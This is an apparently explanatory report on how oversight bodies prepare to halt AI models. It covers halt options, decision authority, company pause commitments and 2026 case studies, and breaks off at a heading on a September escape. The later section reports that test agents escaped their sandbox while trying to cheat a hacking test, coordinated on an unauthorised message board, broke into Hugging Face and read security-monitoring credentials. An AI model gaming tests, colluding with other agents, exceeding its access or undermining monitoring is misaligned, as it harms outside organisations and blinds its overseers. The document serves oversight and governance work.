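# Preparing boards, safety committees and regulators to halt an AI model at short notice

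## What does halting an AI model involve, and who decides?

Halting an AI model means stopping or restricting its training or its use. A halt can range from suspending a single training run to switching off a released product for every customer. The oversight body with authority to order a halt may be a company's board of directors, a committee of that board, an internal safety group or a government regulator. A pause is a halt that the company expects to lift once it has met stated conditions, called restart criteria. A withdrawal takes a released model away from some or all of its users.

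Directors typically meet a few times a year, read papers in advance and vote, but problems with a model can develop much faster than that. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) cite both cases in *Deployment corrections* and point out that neither product had been available long enough for much other software to depend on it. Other software is more likely to depend on a model that has had customers for a year, and an oversight body whose next meeting is six weeks away may have an hour to decide whether to cut those customers off.

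### From training to release

A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers, called weights, and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Training occupies a data centre for weeks or months. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, so they can stop a run and later resume from the last copy, but stopping leaves chips idle and delays the launch.

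The company then usually uses the model internally to write code or run experiments, often before any customer sees it. It can stop internal use by revoking access, though by then its own engineers may rely heavily on the model. Internal use also carries risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places the near-term risk of sabotage by a model mainly inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety.

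After public release, people use the model through an app or through other companies' software, which connects to it through an API, an interface that passes requests to the developer's servers. Because every request goes through those servers, the developer can refuse it. A developer loses this control once it publishes the weights for anyone to download, which is why O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their scheme. It also can't refuse requests to a copy run from stolen weights.

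A company's frontier safety policy, its published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, determines how early in this sequence a worrying test result requires action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two ratings, "High" and "Critical". A High model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and it needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. A Critical model could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model itself misbehaving in large-scale internal use.

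### The range of halts

The usual way of sorting halts comes from O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted cybersecurity incident response to AI and called the measures a developer can take when a released model proves dangerous "deployment corrections". Their categories are restrictions on users, frequency of access, capabilities or features, and use cases, followed by shutdown, which includes withdrawing the model from the market as well as cutting the power. They did not rank these measures by reversibility, so the judgements on reversibility below are inferences from how each measure works.

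| Halt | What it interrupts | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking users | Service to particular people or groups; everyone else carries on | Quick: the company restores the accounts |
| Limiting use | Volume, such as prompts per hour, number of users or number of applications | Quick: the company raises the cap |
| Removing features | Particular abilities, such as handling long documents, accepting further training by customers or setting its own sub-goals | Quick for a filter or a switch; slow if engineers have retrained the model to suppress an ability |
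| Restricting use cases | High-stakes applications, or the model's access to outside tools | Easy for the developer; customers must rebuild what they dismantled |
| Withdrawal | All service from the model, sometimes from earlier versions too | Technically quick, but customers' products may have failed or moved to a rival |
| Powering off | The model and whatever else runs on the same machines | Possible while the weights survive, but slower than restoring access |
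| Decommissioning | The model's existence: the company destroys its data and systems | Permanent, if no copy remains |

O'Brien and colleagues' shutdown category also includes a moratorium, which keeps the model off the market until independent reviewers approve its return. This is really a restart criterion, and a company could attach one to any row.

The list begins at release, so it leaves out two earlier options, pausing a training run and suspending internal use. Both are easy to undo and take nothing away from customers, but they delay the company's schedule.

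Developers can combine measures. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and political operatives then use the model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance for safety-critical work, such as emergency services. Engineers could lift this restriction almost immediately, but it stays in place for several months while staff identify the culprits and improve their tracking, so a halt that is quick to reverse can still last a long time.

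In a second scenario, users of a leaked rival model learn to get past a company's filters faster than its engineers can patch them, and the company's model begins to give out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The company considers exempting approved customers from the shutdown, but it withdraws the model completely because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

### Who holds the decision

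In both scenarios, the people who act are the staff of a security operations centre, who watch a company's systems around the clock, and the chief information security officer, whom they call to an emergency meeting. Neither scenario involves a board. The large developers' published rules give formal authority to more senior people, though often not to the board.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

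That chain suits a planned decision such as a launch. OpenAI keeps a separate playbook for alerts, a written plan of who does what and in which order, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines. The alert may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or a journalist. Staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, grade its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then investigate the cause and extent and, if necessary, contain the incident. Longer-term repairs follow, along with any reports to the authorities that the law requires. Containing an incident could easily mean restricting a model, so a response team may impose the first halt before senior people have met.

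Under the same framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Those conditions are natural candidates for triggers, which are observable events agreed in advance to start a halt or a decision about whether to halt.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The officer is a staff member who implements the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves relevant training and release decisions, and settles questions of interpretation. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the two make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to train or release models that follow from it. They then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with special rights over the board.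 The board and the Trust must explicitly approve going ahead only when the case for it rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The chief executive and the officer do not need this approval to stop.

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how they were filled before the company's planned stock-market listing. Common shareholders elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, which had left one empty. The chief executive could break a tie. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL) cites Reuters in naming its two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell,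 a former White House official. A committee of two is easy to get on a call, but half of it is missing if one member is on a long flight.

The Trust has places for five members. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted four in October: Stubbs, the global-health executive Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs it, the national-security specialist Richard Fontaine and the economist Ben Bernanke. They hold no equity, and Anthropic (2026), announcing Bernanke's appointment, called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Its strongest power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, explains that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Since the board chooses and supervises the chief executive, trustees who disagreed with a decision to keep a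 model running could in principle replace the directors, who could then replace the person who made that decision. This is a serious power, but it works too slowly to be of much use when a model has to be halted within an hour.

Public sources do not settle whether the Trust can stop a model directly. Kahn describes trustees as advising the leadership on major decisions. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, on terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. The approval rule on marginal risk is one documented case of such a veto. Outsiders cannot tell whether there are others because, as loops notes, the trust agreement is not public. The founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they vote together, according to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic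 Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. That is a fair comment on its membership, although it includes a former central banker who has made decisions in a crisis.

Google DeepMind spreads the equivalent role across internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council were to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold.

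Regulators get their authority from law, and it differs between countries. They generally cannot stop a model themselves, so they must get the company, or whoever runs its computers, to act. They also depend heavily on the company for information. OpenAI's staff, for example, first investigate an incident, then work out whether the law in places such as California or the European Union requires them to report it. A regulator may therefore become involved in the decision late, unless it raised the alarm itself.

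Anthropic's policy does not set how often the board or the Trust meets, but it does set how often they receive some information. The company publishes a Risk Report, its main assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and the board hears quarterly about suspected breaches of the policy. The Trust is briefed "regularly", which Anthropic (2026) made a formal requirement only in April. The shortest fixed deadline in the policy is one week, for sending a report to outside reviewers. The only timing given for urgent matters is "promptly", which applies when the company has confirmed a breach that involves a material safety risk.

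Staff have a faster channel. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions an emergency alerting and response system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services, so an alert can reach engineers quickly. Directors may take longer to decide. If they miss the deadline, the outcome depends on the default rule, which sets what happens when nobody has decided. If a company has never written one, the model keeps running in practice.

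### False alarms and missed alarms

An oversight body can err by halting a model that posed no danger (a false alarm) or by letting a dangerous model continue (a missed alarm). Tuning the monitors cannot eliminate both errors, because a more sensitive monitor flags more harmless events as well as more real incidents.

Shutting down a model over a false alarm can break the products that customers have built on it and send those customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries the interruption could lead to loss of life or serious economic harm. They also worry that cautious companies will fall behind careless ones. Repeated false alarms also lead staff to distrust the next alarm.

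The harm from a missed alarm depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

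Let C be the company's loss from a halt, which it bears whether or not the danger is real, and H the harm if the danger is real and nobody acts. If the probability of real danger is p, the expected harm from continuing is p × H. Halting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is greater than C/H.

C can be estimated as the revenue Anthropic would lose by halting all its products for one day. Mowshowitz gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or roughly $180 million a day. If the harm would be $1 billion, a one-day halt is worthwhile only if the danger is at least 18 per cent likely. If the harm would be $200 billion, the threshold is about 0.09 per cent, or one chance in 1,100. The estimate is crude because it leaves out customers' losses, ignores subscriptions that would survive a day's outage, and assumes that the halt comes in time to prevent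 all of the harm. But no plausible correction would close the gap between the two thresholds. Directors who hear that there is a one per cent chance of serious harm therefore cannot tell whether to act until they know how large the harm would be.

This calculation also shows why milder halts are useful. Limiting prompts or suspending one feature is far less disruptive than a full withdrawal, so much weaker evidence can justify it. If a limited measure would contain the harm, an oversight body that is unsure what is happening can start with one while it investigates.

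## What have AI companies promised about pausing, and what became of the promises?

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have tried to settle part of the decision to pause in advance, by publishing the capabilities at which they would stop. Anthropic went first, in September 2023, with a Responsible Scaling Policy based on if-then commitments. If a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

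According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

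The versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026 also covered models already on sale. If Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards, or interim measures that gave the same assurance, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a less capable one. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and made the case for regulation to the US government.

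### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
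|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it can |
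| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

"Highly capable" refers only to the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research itself. Neither promise of delay would apply to a model that could help build a biological weapon but fell short of that point.

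Anthropic therefore promises to wait when it is clearly ahead, or when all its serious rivals are demonstrably careful. It makes no promise to wait when a careless rival is close behind, or when it can't tell how careful its rivals are. It is most likely to face one of these last two situations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and according to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

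Anthropic had updated the policy four times by July 2026 without changing the conditions in the table. Version 3.1, of 2 April, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic described that update as mostly clarification, and the added sentence does not require it to do more than consider a pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 narrowed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, of 8 July, revised the threshold for AI research.

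Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. Its models had approached the old thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the thresholds had done little to persuade other companies or governments to act. US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels might also be impossible for any company to meet alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The policy itself leads with the argument that if one developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

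Critics called the change a broken promise. The timing supports their case, because a commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, where pausing would become expensive. Fortune (2026) concluded that the rewrite left the company significantly less constrained by its own rules. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued. Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply.

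Kaplan's defence is a reasonable argument for a different policy, but it does less to answer people who relied on the original, including candidates who chose Anthropic over its rivals because of its safety practices. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and the procedure for amending it is short. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

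### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, graded the risk that remained after safeguards for each model as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release only models graded medium or below, and it would continue developing only those graded high or below. The board could reverse leadership's decisions. The framework came close to setting a fixed limit on risk, although OpenAI did the grading.

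Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt can end. It may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

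Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, provided for pausing deployment or development if a model reached an alert threshold before protections were ready. It also allowed other responses, such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version added that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, commits the company to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of its listed catastrophes if Meta can't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the condition narrow, because a model that only matches what a rival already offers would not meet it. xAI's framework, from August 2025, is closer to an emergency plan. xAI says it will shut a system down completely if leaving it running would materially raise the likelihood of a catastrophe in a way xAI considers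 unjustifiable, and will keep it off until it has developed a more targeted response.

### When models reached the thresholds

The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic made a judgement on uncertain evidence and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

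The policy led Anthropic to tighten security and build classifiers, which are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic did not pause, because the safeguards were ready in time. But it had also made one requirement easier that same month, when version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic explained that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That may be right, but a board should be suspicious when management relaxes a safeguard just before the company has to have it in place.

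In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required this, because the thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic's most conspicuous restriction on a model up to that point was therefore discretionary, and came less than two months after it had given up its general promise to pause.

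OpenAI came closer to the situation these policies were written for on 7 August 2026, when it concluded that its Astra model may be "Critical" for cybersecurity. That rating covers models able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. "May be" indicates that OpenAI made a judgement without a conclusive test result. The Critical threshold carries a written instruction to halt, and OpenAI did pause training that summer. But the instruction applies to a model that has reached the threshold, so someone still had to decide what to do while it was unclear whether Astra had.

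### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold for AI research has the most elaborate definition of all. Under version 3.4 Anthropic will treat it as met in either of two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
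- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Because these gains multiply, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

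The July revision added the condition about further acceleration. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if progress were much faster than it would be without AI tools, but constant or slowing. It wants the threshold to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help, and it admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

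Within weeks, the figures were close to the threshold of a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below that level. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR's calculation from the private figures gave a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. An estimate this close to the threshold cannot settle the dispute, so somebody has to decide whether to treat it as crossed.

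Zinner traced Anthropic's November decision through successive versions of its stock-market prospectus. In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amendment of 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. On 10 November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its technical report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

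Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it. But forecasts are harder to check than results, and Anthropic redacted METR's account of its forecasts for future models, saying that such details could speed up other developers. Readers therefore know what Anthropic decided but can't assess its reasons.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. For this stage, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and become better than its paid outside testers at finding holes in its own filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the last of these on 6 October, before it announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic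 must also send a Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold to an outside reviewer if the public version is heavily redacted.

On 30 November, Amodei nonetheless announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and says that no incident prompted it. He doesn't mention the threshold or the appendix on competitors in that passage. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety by January is unsatisfactory.

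Press accounts differed on what had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, listed paused launches separately from the training delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nothing public rules this out. Another reader replied that staff would probably expose a sham pause. That is plausible, but it means relying on whistleblowers rather than on the policy.

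### The argument from competition

Every company that has made its promise conditional has used some version of the argument that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead and the world is no safer. In a comparison with nuclear arms control quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

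RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the most careful company leads and 60 per cent if anyone else does. If that company stops alone, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, so it should carry on if it sincerely wants one.

The calculation assumes that rivals ignore the pause. If they follow it with probability q, and a slower industry would have a 95 per cent chance of success, stopping gives 0.95q + 0.60(1 − q). This exceeds 0.80 once q is above about 57 per cent, which is a lot to expect of competitors. But if the careful company is only slightly better than its rivals, and their chance of success is 75 per cent instead of 60, the required probability drops to 25 per cent. The argument depends heavily on how much safer the company is than its rivals,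 and the company itself usually supplies that estimate.

Amodei answers that a leading company can raise the others' standards, because they copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leader also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that this is not worth it if the leader's own standards are inadequate. He adds that a company in second place can set an example too. Amodei concedes this but thinks the effect is weaker.

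The November delay offers limited evidence of how investors react when one company slows down alone. In October Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. It then slowed down by itself, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the preceding weekend. The six-week delay was also much shorter than the open-ended pause the 2023 policy could have required. Still, directors who hear that investors will punish any halt can cite this delay as a counterexample.

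### Shared thresholds and the antitrust suit

Rivals may not keep to one company's promise to pause, so the obvious remedy is a promise that all developers make. In June 2026, OpenAI said that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Late that year, it proposed thresholds that the developers would share.

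Shared thresholds would weaken the competition argument against pausing, since a company that stopped at a threshold could expect the others to stop there too. But it would be no easier to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic and METR struggled to agree on whether one company had crossed one threshold, even though METR had access to confidential data. Agreement would be harder among several companies that used different tests and each had a commercial reason to interpret their own results generously. The companies would also need some way to check on each other, which is one reason Amodei wants legislation. He proposes a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

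Legislation would also remove an antitrust problem. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the merged company that now includes xAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

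American law on such agreements targets coordination between competitors, so a board that halts its own company's model for its own reasons is much safer legally than one that first calls a rival to ask whether it will do the same. The suit makes that call harder. Yet the promises to delay in Anthropic's appendix depend on knowing what rivals are building and how well they protect it, and this is the information competitors' lawyers will now be most reluctant to let them exchange.

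### What a board can rely on

These texts allow a board to stop a model without first proving that it has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic expressly keeps the right to hold back a model in situations its appendix doesn't cover. An executive may be correct that the policy doesn't require a pause, but that isn't a reason against pausing.

Directors can also use the texts to challenge management. If OpenAI's management wants to relax a safeguard because a rival has released something dangerous, the board's safety committee can ask for evidence that each of the framework's conditions has been met. Anthropic's board votes on every change to the company's policy, so it can refuse to weaken a requirement shortly before a model is due to meet it.

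Directors can't rely on written thresholds alone to decide whether to pause, because they may never get clear evidence that one has been crossed. In all four cases, people had to interpret incomplete evidence or act outside the thresholds. Anthropic made its determination about AI research months after the period in which METR thinks the threshold may have been crossed.

Anthropic's current policy also contains little about released models. It mentions delaying development and deployment, but it no longer includes the earlier undertaking to withdraw a model and substitute a weaker one. No clause sets out what the board should do if a product with millions of users becomes dangerous outside working hours.

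The newest promise is easier to check than most. Lotz reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days according to Nolan, for significantly more powerful models. Someone must still judge which models qualify, but after that a director can check compliance by asking, before the wait ends, whether anyone has started using the model for this research.

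## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in summer 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work after learning that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Both cases began with tests of hacking ability, which developers use to measure how dangerous a model could be. The developer runs the model as an agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps. The agent works on hacking problems inside a sandbox, an isolated group of computers, with the usual safeguards switched off so that the test shows its full ability. Developers also use sandboxes for reinforcement learning (RL), a stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

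In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents had been sharing information on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

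### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contains enough dates to reconstruct what staff knew and what they did about it.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that reached the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
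| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the same service | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders handling the incident still didn't know about the message board | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
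| 19 July | A new alert arrived at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | Passwords found in the investigation matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test completely and cut network access |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the break-in | Disclosed it publicly |

OpenAI does not name the team that saw the first signs in late May or say whether that team could have stopped a run itself. It says that misbehaving agents don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which suggests that nobody was sure who was responsible for dealing with the problem.

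That explanation fits 27 June less well. By then the warning had reached incident responders, who had traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym and knew about the message board. The on-call staff still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI does not give their reasons or name whoever received the advice. The warning did not get beyond incident response, and eight days later the leaders in charge of the July incident did not know about the message board.

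In its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the technical report, OpenAI admits that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The post mentions the sighting in May but leaves out the advice of 27 June, which appears only in the technical report.

Stopping a test run is one of the least disruptive ways to halt a model. It wastes some computing time and delays a measurement, but customers don't notice. OpenAI had so little to lose that a fairly weak suspicion would have justified stopping on 27 June. Still, the advice must have looked better that day than it does in hindsight, and OpenAI's reports don't show how many similar alerts the same staff had rightly dismissed.

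The restart on 7 July probably did more damage. Staff had treated the incident as an ordinary break-in. They blocked the route the agents had used, removed a shared password, told the software's maker about the flaw and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. These repairs were sensible, but they did not change the models, some of which had learned during training to look for this kind of gap. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests resumed, and had set up a new message board by that evening. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

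On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A slower response could have left the company less able to see what its agents were doing.

OpenAI now runs monitors that read models' reasoning while the models work. It estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but an alert helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, and the people who received an alert on 27 June did not stop the run.

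### What OpenAI stopped, and when it restarted

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The company restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

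Switching off the models responsible took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using that family of models was shut down, but a director who was told this would have been misinformed. OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the main model to 25 July, and on 29 July staff shut down another saved version from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic.

OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune (2026), it had never before paused any part of development over safety. Its explanations for the pause don't quite match. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and it also pointed to its finding about Astra. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and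 was meant to give OpenAI time to harden its training systems. The second account fits the dates better. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the start of the pause in late July, before the Astra determination of 7 August. If so, OpenAI used its own judgement to begin the pause, before its framework could have required one.

On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity also remained paused. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller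 experiments.

Those requirements mostly concerned the environments models ran in: stronger sandboxes, less access to the internet, and monitoring of all RL training and testing that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, which was a good choice because a halt lasts longer if safety researchers have to stop too. The condition for the largest run was vaguer, because OpenAI did not publish how much evidence of good behaviour would be enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the run met a standard fixed in advance or management simply became comfortable with it.

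### The escape in September

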